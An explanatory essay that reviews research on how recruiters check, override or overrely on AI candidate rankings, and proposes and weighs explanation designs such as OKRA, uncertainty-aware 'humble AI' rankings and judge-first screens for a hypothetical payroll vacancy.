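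A bigger problem is that recruiters looked at the lists for some kinds of job more than others. The model produced 100 names for every job, whether or not the recruiter looked. In these full lists, the ratio was 0.66 for the jobs where recruiters looked and 0.64 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.61 for the jobs they skipped. So the two sets of jobs differed by about 0.05 before recruiters did anything. For the top candidates alone, the difference was about 0.03. The choice of jobs could therefore explain most or all of the apparent benefit of looking at the lists.

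The ratio also depends heavily on the mix of jobs because it compares the people selected with everyone in the database rather than with the people qualified for each vacancy. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if recruiters contacted every qualified woman.

Recruiters' choices from the lists they looked at are better evidence of oversight. On those jobs, the ratio was 0.71 for the model's top candidates and 0.79 for the people recruiters picked from the same lists. The difference can't come from a different mix of jobs, so recruiters weren't just contacting whoever was at the top.

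It is less clear why their picks included more women. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in the search results, so recruiters who wanted a balanced shortlist would have had to guess candidates' gender from other details. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the model picked up a bias from the period when recruiters could still see names and photos. If so, recruiters may have improved the balance just by judging the CVs without that information.

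A more balanced shortlist also isn't necessarily more accurate. Of the 1.35 million people contacted, about 15% replied positively, 14% negatively, and the rest didn't reply. Kaya and Bogers don't break these replies down by whether the recruiter had looked at the list, so we can't tell whether recruiters who skipped it missed good candidates.

### Feeling in control without checking

Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals in late 2025. The interviewees more often described the opposite, accepting the software's output with little checking. Besides the recruiter with the unchecked filter and the one with the rarely read transcripts, a third described an AI agent that screens applicants by itself. It approves about 15%, and she said she could "almost blindly" move those on to an interview.

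The recruiter with the AI agent still felt in control, because she was responsible for the outcome and the bot only did what she told it to do. But a recruiter can be responsible for a decision without having examined it. Recruiters interviewed by Schellingerhout and colleagues in 2023 wanted to feel that they had the final say. This recruiter has that feeling even though the agent does most of the choosing.

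Her approach makes some sense for the people the agent approves, since the interview will probably expose anyone unsuitable. The people it rejects get no similar check. If the 15% is a share of all applicants, the agent has in effect decided the outcome for the other 85%.

Some mistakes occur before the software scores any candidates. A director of recruitment told Surati and colleagues that his team had evaluated candidates with an AI-written rubric that included an item by mistake. The item was partway down the rubric, at number seven, and nobody noticed it until it had distorted the ranking. A recruiter who carefully checked each candidate's score against the rubric would have missed the mistake. Checklist explanations are particularly prone to this problem because they show whether a candidate meets each criterion but not whether the criterion belongs on the list.

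These interviews can't show how common unchecked acceptance is. Surati and colleagues spoke only to people who used generative AI in hiring, so the sample leaves out anyone who refuses to use it. They messaged 560 people on LinkedIn, and 19 took part. Even within this group, attitudes varied a lot. One recruiter, who still ran keyword searches by hand to find the best candidates, said of AI screening, "I don't trust it at all." Another, in her first year or so of recruiting, couldn't think of any task she shouldn't give to AI.

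### Large numbers leave less time for checking

Interviews from before ChatGPT suggest that recruiters examine candidates less closely when they have more people to hire. *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (Li, Lassiter and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 15 recruiters and HR professionals between June and September 2020. About half of them used software that scored tests, games or video interviews. The paper compares four employers, ranging from an agency with several dozen roles to fill to a multinational hiring thousands of people for identical call-centre jobs. Recruiters took less part in evaluating candidates at the employers that hired more people.

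Four employers are too few to establish a rule, but the details are plausible. An HR analyst who worked on internships said the lowest-scoring candidates were rarely reviewed. A talent manager with 41 completed tests used the predicted scores to decide whom to look at first, then marked the tests by hand and treated a large gap between the two scores as a problem. This is a reasonable way to use a ranking, but hardly anyone could do it for thousands of applicants.

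Time pressure probably has a similar effect. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time per job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the gender balance of the shortlists varied so much from month to month. They didn't test this directly, for example by comparing how often recruiters skipped the list in busy and quiet months.

Recruiters in the 2025 interviews said generative AI had further increased the number of applications by letting candidates apply for many jobs at once, including ones they are plainly unsuited to. One recruiter complained of salespeople applying to be content editors. More applications push recruiters towards automatic filters.

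The same flood of applications has also made some recruiters more suspicious of the best matches. One said that no candidate is perfect, so when someone looks perfect she examines their experience more closely. Another treated bold type in a CV as a sign that AI might have written it. Top-ranked candidates may therefore sometimes get extra scrutiny, especially if the score rewards CVs that echo the job ad. However, the recruiters were checking whether the CV was genuine, not whether the ranking was right. Several also said they now relied more on gut instinct, which could easily be worse than the ranking.

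### Knowing the client, and having other ways to search

Recruiters override the software more readily when they have information it lacks. For *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, Fernandez Cruz (2024) interviewed 42 US recruiters between October 2020 and August 2021. They worked in high-volume recruitment, where a vacancy typically draws at least 250 applications, and most used LinkedIn Recruiter to find candidates. Most adjusted the software's suggestions using what they knew about the client or the hiring manager. A technical recruiter said that some recommended people lacked what she needed, and that if a client disliked someone she sent, "that reflects back on me."

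Six recruiters stuck closely to the listed requirements. Some knew little about the firm they were recruiting for, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the software. Others had little freedom to disagree, because they worked for hiring managers who set strict rules and wanted to screen a long list themselves.

More knowledge doesn't always lead to better decisions. One legal recruiter said she wouldn't send even her best candidate to a conservative law firm if their profile had a Black Lives Matter banner. Others used graduation dates to guess people's ages, or judged "polish" from a profile photo. Fernandez Cruz argues that such judgements can bring bias into a process that looks data-driven. Employers therefore can't assume that recruiters who override a ranking are correcting its mistakes.

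Years of experience are a poor guide to who will skip the software. The interviews by Li and colleagues include four people who used candidate-search tools in very different ways:

- A technical recruiter with five years' experience avoided the AI suggestions as far as she could and searched by hand. She worked outside the main technology centres and had often hired people who met only 75% or 80% of the requirements, whom she feared the software would miss.
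- A director with six years' experience dropped his tool because he could do everything it did "with a little bit of time".
- A recruiter with 22 years' experience liked his tool so much that he paid for it himself when his employer wouldn't.
- A newcomer with six months' experience found the software surprisingly easy and thought that recruiters without it were at a disadvantage.

The first two trusted their own searches more than the software's matches, while the other two valued its speed. After the keenest user liked several profiles of people at Google, the software showed him only people who worked there, and he couldn't find a way to correct it precisely. He kept using it because he expected it to improve.

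The technical recruiter also had a bad experience with the rankings when she searched for Python developers. The top candidates had used Python, but not for the web development she needed. She had kept her search terms broad to avoid excluding anyone, which probably made the ranking worse. Recruiters who distrust a tool may give it less information, get poorer results and then trust it even less.

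She also noticed that recruitment websites were removing manual search options, so some recruiters may use AI rankings because they have few alternatives. Employers also push recruiters to use AI. One of the recruiters interviewed in 2025 said that using AI to be more productive would be a company goal for the following year, and another said her company was asking them to use it. Such instructions make it harder to skip the software, but they don't require anyone to accept its output. Still, a recruiter who has a target for using AI and no extra time to check it is likely to use the software and accept its output unchecked.

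### Does a more accurate AI make recruiters careless?

Recruiters might check an AI less once they learn that it is usually right. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, describes an experiment designed to test this. The experiment is well known, but its main conclusion is weaker than its reputation suggests.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through a freelancing platform, at their usual hourly rates, and told them a client needed help screening applicants for a software engineering job. Each recruiter read 44 applications and decided only whether each applicant's mathematical ability was good enough for an interview. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so every decision had a right answer. More accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

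The recruiters worked either alone or with one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. The instructions stated the accuracy, and the recruiters could test it on eight practice applications with feedback. They saw a recommendation for each applicant but no reasons. These are the estimates for the 32 applications that counted, after excluding recruiters who failed an attention check:

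| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs were less accurate because they paid less attention. But the share of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The conclusion is based on the score in the last row, which also takes into account whether people were confident when right and unsure when wrong. The difference in that score is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

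The difference in time is much more convincing. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI. However, those with the 85% AI spent almost as long as those with no AI, so the worse AI may have slowed people down rather than the better one making them less attentive. Recruiters had to click to open each part of an application, and the number of clicks hardly differed between the groups. The extra time may therefore have gone into weighing up a doubtful recommendation rather than looking for more information.

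Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the AI that was 85% accurate would have done much better by always following it. They followed it on about 74 applications out of 100 and got about 74 right. For both figures to hold, they must have overruled it roughly 18 times when it was right and only about 8 of the 15 times it was wrong.

For the 75% AI, the same calculation implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who got 28% wrong when working alone. Perhaps that AI's mistakes were unusually obvious, or perhaps the published estimates are slightly inconsistent. Either way, both calculations are rough.

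Collins suggests removing the recruiter from simple prediction tasks like this one. That seems right here, but the task was very narrow. Recruiters had to ignore everything except mathematical ability, and the AI's accuracy was known. An employer ranking real candidates usually doesn't know how often the ranking is right, and cares about things the model may not measure, such as whether Eva would really mind the commute.

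Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, although he is more optimistic about the difference in time. Apart from the percentages, the two groups' instructions differed only slightly, for example in saying that the AI had been performing "very well" or "well", so it is unclear which words people were responding to. No replication with recruiters seems to have appeared.

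Some accounts of the research leave out these doubts. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking". Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, reports that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI, when in fact the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better on average.

Dell'Acqua also reports that the advantage of the 75% AI came from experienced recruiters. Compared with having no AI, it raised their share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points, but raised less experienced recruiters' share by only 0.4 points. The groups were small and the estimates imprecise, so this is weak evidence at best. Recruiters also counted as experienced if they agreed that they had considerable experience, which may partly measure confidence.

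### Is it worth a recruiter's time to check?

Much of this behaviour would make sense if recruiters weighed the effort of checking against the trouble a mistake would cause them. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a similar idea with their mazes. In one of their five studies, with 114 people, offering more money for correct answers made people less likely to follow wrong advice. None of the studies involved recruiters.

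A simple version of the idea needs three quantities. Let $p$ be the recruiter's estimate of the chance that the software is wrong, $L$ the cost to the recruiter if the mistake goes unnoticed, and $c$ the cost of checking. The recruiter should check if

$$p \times L > c$$

Dell'Acqua's theoretical model uses almost the same rule. Its recruiter makes an effort only when the chance of being wrong without it is greater than the burden of the effort.

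Suppose it takes the agency recruiter two minutes to read a CV properly, and sending the transport company an unsuitable candidate costs an hour of apologies and extra searching. With invented chances of error, the rule gives these results:

| Situation | Chance of error | Cost of a mistake to the recruiter | Expected cost | Cost of checking | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor is at the top, and the software is fairly good | 10% | 60 min | 6 min | 2 min | Yes |
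| The software improves | 2% | 60 min | 1.2 min | 2 min | No |
| It also links each claim to a line in her CV | 2% | 60 min | 1.2 min | 0.5 min | Yes |
| Someone in 84th place may deserve an interview | 5% | 0 min | 0 min | 2 min | No |

The second row illustrates the concern behind Dell'Acqua's experiment, that a better system can make checking not worth the time. The third row shows how an explanation could make checking worthwhile again, but only if its links lead the recruiter to the mistakes that matter. If checking finds only half of those mistakes, the expected time saved falls to 0.6 minutes, barely more than the time checking takes.

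The last row is more troubling because the recruiter doesn't face the same consequences as everyone else. If the person in 84th place would have been the best hire, the transport company loses a good employee and the candidate loses a job, but the recruiter will probably never find out. Even a very conscientious recruiter who weighed only the consequences for themselves would leave that CV unread. This fits the HR analyst's remark that low scorers rarely got a review, and the case of the recruiter who didn't double-check which candidates her filter had removed.

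Skipping a ranking also fits this reasoning if searching by hand is counted as a third option. The director who dropped his tool thought his own searches were nearly as quick and at least as good. A recruiter who knows a client well can search with less effort than one who is new to the client, which may be why the recruiters who knew little about the firm relied on the listed criteria.

The results for the near-perfect AI are hard to explain. The recruiters knew it was right more than 99% of the time and earned more if they were accurate, so they should have almost always followed it. Yet they overruled it on about 15% of applications and spent nearly as long on each one as people without AI. They were paid by the hour, so they may have had little reason to hurry. But that doesn't explain why they trusted their own judgement over the AI's. Perhaps they didn't believe the stated accuracy,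 or felt that a client who hires a recruiter expects an opinion.

People also don't always weigh whether a tool is worth using or its output worth checking. One recruiter in the 2025 interviews said of generative AI, "Sometimes it's helpful, sometimes it's not," and added that she used it all the time anyway. Nobody on the team with the faulty rubric had thought that item seven might be wrong, so they never considered whether to check it. The students who overlooked what the criterion bars showed may not have thought of checking either.

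The cost account is also too easy to fit to interviews, because almost any behaviour looks reasonable if researchers can choose the costs after seeing it. A fair test would set the costs in advance. For example, an agency could tell half of its recruiters that a colleague will review ten randomly chosen rejections each week, and then count how often each half opens CVs from the bottom of the list. If the account is right, the recruiters who expect a review should open more of these CVs, even though everyone sees the same ranking and explanations.

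## How should explanations for hiring professionals be designed?

Designers can write an explanation to convince a recruiter that the ranking is right, or to help the recruiter form their own view. In their paper on a 2024 experiment, Schellingerhout and colleagues call these approaches persuasion and decision support, and they recommend decision support.

Noor tops the list for the payroll job in Rotterdam. A persuasive text about her might read: "Noor is the best match. She has three years of payroll experience, works well with Excel and wants to do payroll full time." A supportive text could use many of the same facts: "Noor meets both requirements. She has no payroll diploma and no experience in transport. Payroll was only part of her last job, so ask how much of it she did herself."

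### When does it make sense to persuade?

Persuading recruiters to follow a model makes sense if the model is usually right when they disagree with it. This was true of the 85% accurate AI in Dell'Acqua's experiment. An explanation that stopped recruiters from overruling it would have led to about ten more correct decisions per hundred and probably saved time.

In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) point out that human review also has drawbacks. They cite Hoffman and colleagues (2018), who found that managers who overrode a job test's recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. This is a correlation, and those managers may have had harder vacancies to fill, but it is a good reason not to assume that every override is an improvement.

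But explanations also persuade people when the model is wrong. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, with 752 online participants who played hiring managers. Each participant judged 40 invented candidates with ratings for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined whom the company would hire. For each candidate, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again.

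The AI never saw the ratings for personality fit. Participants saw these ratings only in the last 20 rounds, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have the ratings. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, while others also saw a short or long version of its reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, first 20 rounds | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
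| Agreed with the AI, last 20 rounds | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between the two halves | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

In the first half, the AI was more accurate than people working alone, so following it more often helped a little. In the second half, people had the most important fact, which the AI lacked, but seeing its reasoning still made them follow it more. The harm is probably smaller than it appears in the last row. Seeing the reasoning slightly raised accuracy in the first half, and that higher starting point reduces the gain between the halves even if people finish at the same level.

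Recruiters often have this kind of extra knowledge. If Eva has just told the recruiter that she is moving to Rotterdam, a fluent paragraph on why Noor ranks first is likely to make it harder for the recruiter to use that information.

Explanations designed to support recruiters' decisions rather than persuade them leave more room for recruiters' own knowledge, but they take longer to read and may go unused. Recruiters at Jobindex skipped the recommendations on more than a third of jobs, and most participants in the 2024 experiment overlooked the weights in the explanations. The recommendation to support rather than persuade is the researchers' interpretation of how people used a single design, since the experiment didn't compare a supportive design with a persuasive one.

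### Five proposals from the 2024 experiment

Schellingerhout and colleagues derived their proposals from what the 30 participants said and did, and haven't tested them.

The explanations would list the most promising matches, each with its main strengths and drawbacks. Some participants had assumed that every argument was in the candidate's favour, and a heading such as "Drawbacks" would correct that. But such lists can also make drawbacks look equally important when they aren't. Noor's lack of transport experience and Daan's lack of payroll experience would each take up one line, although the company requires payroll experience and only prefers transport experience. The researchers also want the text to state precisely how much each factor counted, which would help show the difference.

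Listing a candidate's drawbacks requires a model that can mark factors as negative, which attention weights can't do. The researchers had predicted that users would benefit from negative weights, and they regard this as confirmed, although no participant asked for them. Their evidence is that high weights on things that seemed irrelevant confused people. But a weak model may have given high weights to things that really were irrelevant, and making those weights negative wouldn't make the explanation more sensible.

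Several participants found the explanations too generic and wanted explicit references to the CV and the vacancy. The researchers suggest showing the CV with the relevant parts highlighted and selectable. In the closest test so far, Cecil and colleagues coloured the influential words in CVs, and this didn't help students reject wrong verdicts. However, their heatmaps didn't include any claims about those words. If an explanation links "two years of payroll work: met" to a particular line of the CV, the recruiter can check the claim against that line.

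Participants wanted to verify hard requirements, such as a minimum level of education, before considering the rest of a recommendation. The researchers therefore propose separating hard requirements from soft ones. For the payroll job, recruiters would immediately see that Daan lacks the required experience. But this separation also gives a lot of power to whoever labels the requirements, and one recruiter interviewed by Li and colleagues had often hired people who didn't meet all of them. A cautious design would keep Daan on the screen with the unmet requirement at the top, and let the recruiter decide whether to rule him out.

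The last proposal is to let users choose which factors to see. Some participants wondered why a feature was or wasn't in the explanation, and some wanted to limit the graph to the aspects of the vacancy they cared about most. Letting them choose would reduce clutter, but it conflicts with the researchers' aim of creating healthy friction, because a recruiter who looks only at the factors they already care about won't see a reason to reconsider. Designers could avoid this by always showing the strongest drawback, whatever the recruiter selects.

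### Why did few people want to know why one candidate beat another?

The researchers had also predicted that everyone would want an explanation of why one option ranked above another, but they found no general demand for this. Participants sometimes struggled to pick the best option, but they decided by making their own comparisons, based on what they considered relevant experience. Some already found the screen overwhelming, so the researchers concluded that adding comparative explanations would probably make it worse.

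This finding may not apply to real rankings. The five candidates appeared in random order, so participants had no ranking to question. Five candidates are also few enough to compare by hand. In the 2023 interviews, where the system recommended one candidate, a hiring manager asked why it hadn't recommended someone who seemed closer to the vacancy.

Explaining every pair of candidates would be impractical, because a list of $n$ candidates contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 10 for a list of five but 190 for a list of 20. Showing the same few facts about every candidate, in the same order, would let recruiters make the comparisons they need without reading an explanation for each one.

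### OKRA explains each side separately

A single explanation can mislead in a case like Eva's. She is the best qualified of the three but ranks last because the model predicts that she probably wouldn't want the job. OKRA, the 2025 model by Schellingerhout and colleagues, can explain its candidate-side and company-side scores separately. Eva's company-side explanation could list her eight years of payroll work and her diploma, while her candidate-side explanation could list the commute and her wish to lead a team. A hiring manager who saw both would be much less likely to think that she ranked last for lack of qualifications.

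OKRA also tries to separate positive from negative factors. It uses four attention heads, parts of the network that each produce a separate set of weights, so that each side can have a positive and a negative explanation. The researchers don't report whether the separation works. They could test it by removing a link that the model marks as negative and checking whether the score rises.

The researchers tested how well OKRA orders matches, using past data from an unnamed company and from Zhaopin. On a scale where 1 is a perfect top ten, OKRA scored 0.77 on the company's data and 0.85 on Zhaopin's. The next-best models scored 0.68 and 0.74. No recruiters took part, and the researchers acknowledge that none of the intended users has evaluated the explanations. As Zhao and Wei argue in their review, better results on past data don't prove that a system improves hiring.

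To save computing power, OKRA reads only the first 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each long text, which limits the claims its explanations can link to the CV. It also uses structured data such as skills and past jobs. If Noor's payroll work appeared only in the third paragraph of her description, OKRA wouldn't have read it, so an accurate explanation of its score couldn't cite it.

The researchers plan a large user study of OKRA's explanations. In an earlier research plan, Schellingerhout proposed measuring whether explanations make a real job recommender seem more useful, transparent and trustworthy. Those ratings alone wouldn't show whether recruiters choose better candidates.

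### Humble AI shows how uncertain the order is

The "humble AI" prototype by Nair and colleagues addresses a different problem, the false precision of a ranked list. It rescores candidates with random parts of their data hidden, then orders them by expected rank, which is their average place across the runs. If $p_j$ is a candidate's chance of finishing in place $j$, the expected rank is

$$\sum_j j \, p_j$$

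Invented figures for the payroll job show how this could change the list:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Expected rank | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.7 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| Eva | 40% | 10% | 50% | 2.1 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Daan | 10% | 60% | 30% | 2.2 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

Eva moves ahead of Daan because she comes first whenever a run hides her commute. It's useful for the recruiter to know that her place depends heavily on this one fact, but that doesn't mean anyone is unsure where she lives. Hiding data measures how sensitive the ranking is to missing information, which is only one kind of uncertainty.

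The recruiter can adjust how many candidates appear in the separate table of uncertain cases. The prototype selects them by entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, which is high when a candidate's chances are spread evenly over many places. Entropy ignores how far apart those places are, so in the example it is highest for Noor, even though Eva's rank varies between first and last. Variance would be highest for Eva, and is arguably closer to what a recruiter would mean by an uncertain rank.

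Nair and colleagues tested the method in a simulation. They added random noise to the scores of candidates whose true order was known, and found that ranking candidates by their average place recovered that order better than a single noisy score did. This is unsurprising, since averaging cancels out random errors. But averaging doesn't cancel out errors that always go in the same direction, such as undervaluing people with unusual careers, which is one of the problems the researchers want to solve.

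They also applied the method to 16 real job descriptions, each with a pool of 1,000 candidates and a list of 50. The ordinary and humble lists typically shared only about 13 names, though they shared 41 for a warehouse job and none for a business development manager. The test can't show whether the original rankings were very fragile or the method hid too much information.

Recruiters at the workshop discussed the design but didn't use it to choose candidates. In response to the warning about the separate table, the researchers suggested merging the two lists. They have not yet published an experiment with users.

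### Do recommendations lower the bar?

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested a more radical kind of decision support that makes no recommendation. Their 290 participants, members of the UK public, saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The puzzles included misleading clues. The AI's advice, written in advance by GPT-4, was right 70% of the time.

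Some participants had no AI. Others got a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A final group got no recommendation but could explore the evidence and its uncertainty.

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. What changed was the amount of evidence people needed before saying yes. An invented example from hiring shows how this can happen. Two recruiters each judge 100 suitable and 100 unsuitable candidates:

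| | Suitable candidates accepted | Unsuitable candidates accepted | Correct decisions | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict recruiter | 70 | 10 | 80% | 0.38 |
| Lenient recruiter | 90 | 30 | 80% | −0.38 |

The threshold comes from signal detection theory, a standard way to separate how well people tell cases apart from how readily they say yes:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of suitable candidates accepted, $F$ is the share of unsuitable ones accepted, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The two recruiters are equally accurate, but the strict one overlooks 30 suitable candidates and the lenient one puts forward 30 unsuitable ones.

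Compared with no AI, the threshold in Benk and Miller's experiment was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.21 lower with the exploration tool added, and 0.34 lower with an explanation added. Without a recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding an explanation therefore coincided with the largest shift, similar to the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which displaying the AI's reasoning increased agreement.

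The case against recommendations is weaker than it first appears. The estimates have standard errors of about 0.06, so the gap between 0.09 and 0.19 may be chance. The gap between having no recommendation and having one with an explanation is much less likely to be chance. People without AI were very cautious, with a threshold of about 1.16 (0 is neutral), so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Accepting candidates on less evidence may even be good at the first stage of hiring, where a mistake leads only to an unnecessary phone call, but it would be worse in a final decision.

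A ranking is a kind of recommendation, since putting a candidate first suggests that the recruiter should start with them. An employer with 1,000 applicants can hardly do without a ranking, but it could use one to pick ten people and then show recruiters those ten in random order, without scores. No one seems to have tested this with recruiters.

### Asking recruiters to judge first

A less drastic option is to hide the ranking until the recruiter has given their own view. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions because they force people to think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, making people consider why an AI might be wrong reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. However, people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

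*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) similarly found that people reported a higher workload with every friction design it tested than with an ordinary chatbot. Many of the designs also felt like more work than writing without AI, which would be a problem for a tool that recruiters are free to ignore.

Evidence from hiring is limited. *Check the box!* cites an experiment in which some people saw an automated ranking first, while others saw it only after listening to recordings of the candidates and making an initial choice. Those who chose first felt more capable and were more satisfied with their decisions, though this doesn't mean their decisions were better.

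In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, all participants made their own judgments before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the AI's reasoning still made them underuse what they knew. Judging first is therefore not enough to prevent overreliance. It may have reduced overreliance, but the experiment had no group that saw the recommendation first, so we can't tell.

Recruiters could also commit to their criteria by writing down what matters for the payroll job before they see any names. This takes a few minutes per vacancy and adds no time per CV. *Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions*, a 2017 set of computer experiments, found that people chose better with more structured decision tools, none of which used AI.

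### A decision-support screen for the payroll job

A screen that combines these ideas might open with this line: "This order combines fit with the job and likely interest, including travel distance. It is not a ranking by qualifications." Below it, each candidate would have the same rows:

| | Noor | Daan | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required: two years of payroll | Met: "ran the monthly payroll", 3 years | Not met: no payroll work in CV | Met: 8 years at a bus company |
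| Required: good Excel | Met | Met | Met |
| Preferred: transport experience | No | No | Yes |
| Preferred: payroll diploma | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fit for the company | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Likely interest | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Main point against | Payroll was only part of her job | Has never run a payroll | Lives 90 minutes away |
| Range of places | 1st to 3rd, most often 1st | Mostly 2nd | Either 1st or 3rd |
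| Worth asking | How much of the payroll did she do? | Would the company train him? | Would she commute or move? |

Each claim about a candidate's experience would link to the line in the CV that supports it. The recruiter would mark each candidate as "call", "maybe" or "no" before seeing the scores and the range of places in the ranking.

The first screen should show the evidence behind a candidate's score. In *Check the box!*, 93 participants, mostly students, chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard with planted errors. Participants who saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality chose no better than those who saw one match score per applicant. The errors were visible only on the pages behind the overview, and people who opened more of those pages tended to choose better. They may have been more careful people, but putting the evidence on the overview would at least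 let everyone see it without opening another page.

The features have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Feature | Problem it addresses | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Line on how the order works | Recruiters take the list for a ranking by qualification | Only proposed. HR managers who saw ranking criteria in *Explained, yet misunderstood* often understood the list less well |
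| Requirements first | Recruiters want to see deal-breakers immediately | Recruiters asked for it. Similar bars didn't help students reject wrong advice |
| Links to the CV | Checking claims takes too long | No test with rankings. Source passages reduced reliance on AI in another task |
| Main point against | Readers assume that every factor favours the candidate | Only proposed |
| Two separate scores | A low score for interest looks like poor qualifications | OKRA produces them, but there are no results from users |
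| Range of places | A small difference looks decisive | A simulation and a workshop |
| Same rows for everyone | One candidate's explanation can't show who is better | Only proposed |
| Judging before seeing scores | The ranking influences how recruiters read the CV | Greater satisfaction in one hiring experiment, less overreliance in other fields |

No experiment has shown that any of these features leads recruiters to choose better candidates from an AI ranking. The features may also work less well together, because the screen has nine rows and some participants in the 2024 experiment felt overwhelmed by three explanations. The screen could first show the text that recruiters preferred in 2023, with the table one click away, but many recruiters might then never open the table.

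### Is the extra time worth it?

In Benk and Miller's experiment, people took 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, and 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone. A word puzzle isn't a CV, but the difference of about 20 seconds gives a rough idea of the cost:

| Where the recruiter spends 20 extra seconds | Extra time per vacancy |
|---|---|
| On the 23 people a Jobindex recruiter contacts | 8 minutes |
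| On all 106 CVs a Jobindex recruiter views | 35 minutes |
| On 266 candidates, the most that one recruiter reviewed in the first *Better Together* experiment | 1.5 hours |
| On 3,000 applicants | 17 hours |

Jobindex's recruiters complete about 2,100 jobs a month, so spending 35 extra minutes on each would require roughly seven or eight more full-time recruiters. Eight minutes per vacancy seems much easier to justify. But if recruiters checked only the people they plan to contact, they would never find a good candidate in 84th place. They could spend a few more minutes on five randomly chosen CVs from further down the list, which would also give the agency some idea of which good candidates its ranking places too low.

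AI may free up time that employers could use for more careful checks. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes an assistant that gathers and scores information about applicants and leaves the final decision to a person. In a test on 64 real applicants for a programming job, finding each qualified candidate took 1.70 hours with the system, compared with 3.33 hours for an experienced recruiter. But the test covered only one vacancy and used the recruiter's judgement as its reference, so it can't show whether the system found good people whom the recruiter had missed.

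An employer could also spend the money on better information about candidates. In *Better Together*, giving recruiters information from AI-led interviews raised the share of candidates who passed the final interview by about 20 percentage points. The managers who conducted the final interviews didn't know which process each candidate had come through. In Cecil and colleagues' experiments, explanations made no clear difference to participants' accuracy when the recommendation was wrong. These experiments measured different things, but if an employer has to choose, new evidence about candidates looks like the better investment.

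Auditors should also do most of the checking for bias. When Schellingerhout and colleagues examined OKRA's recommendations as a whole, they found that vacancies outside the urbanised area made up about 66% of the data but only 60% of the recommendations. No single explanation could have revealed this gap, but once an auditor has measured it, the company can correct the model for every recruiter who uses it.

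Audits and better models can't supply information that only the candidate has. If Eva would happily move to Rotterdam but the database doesn't record this, even an accurate model will rank her too low. A screen showing that her rank depends on the commute is quick to read, and the recruiter can find out with one phone call whether she would move.
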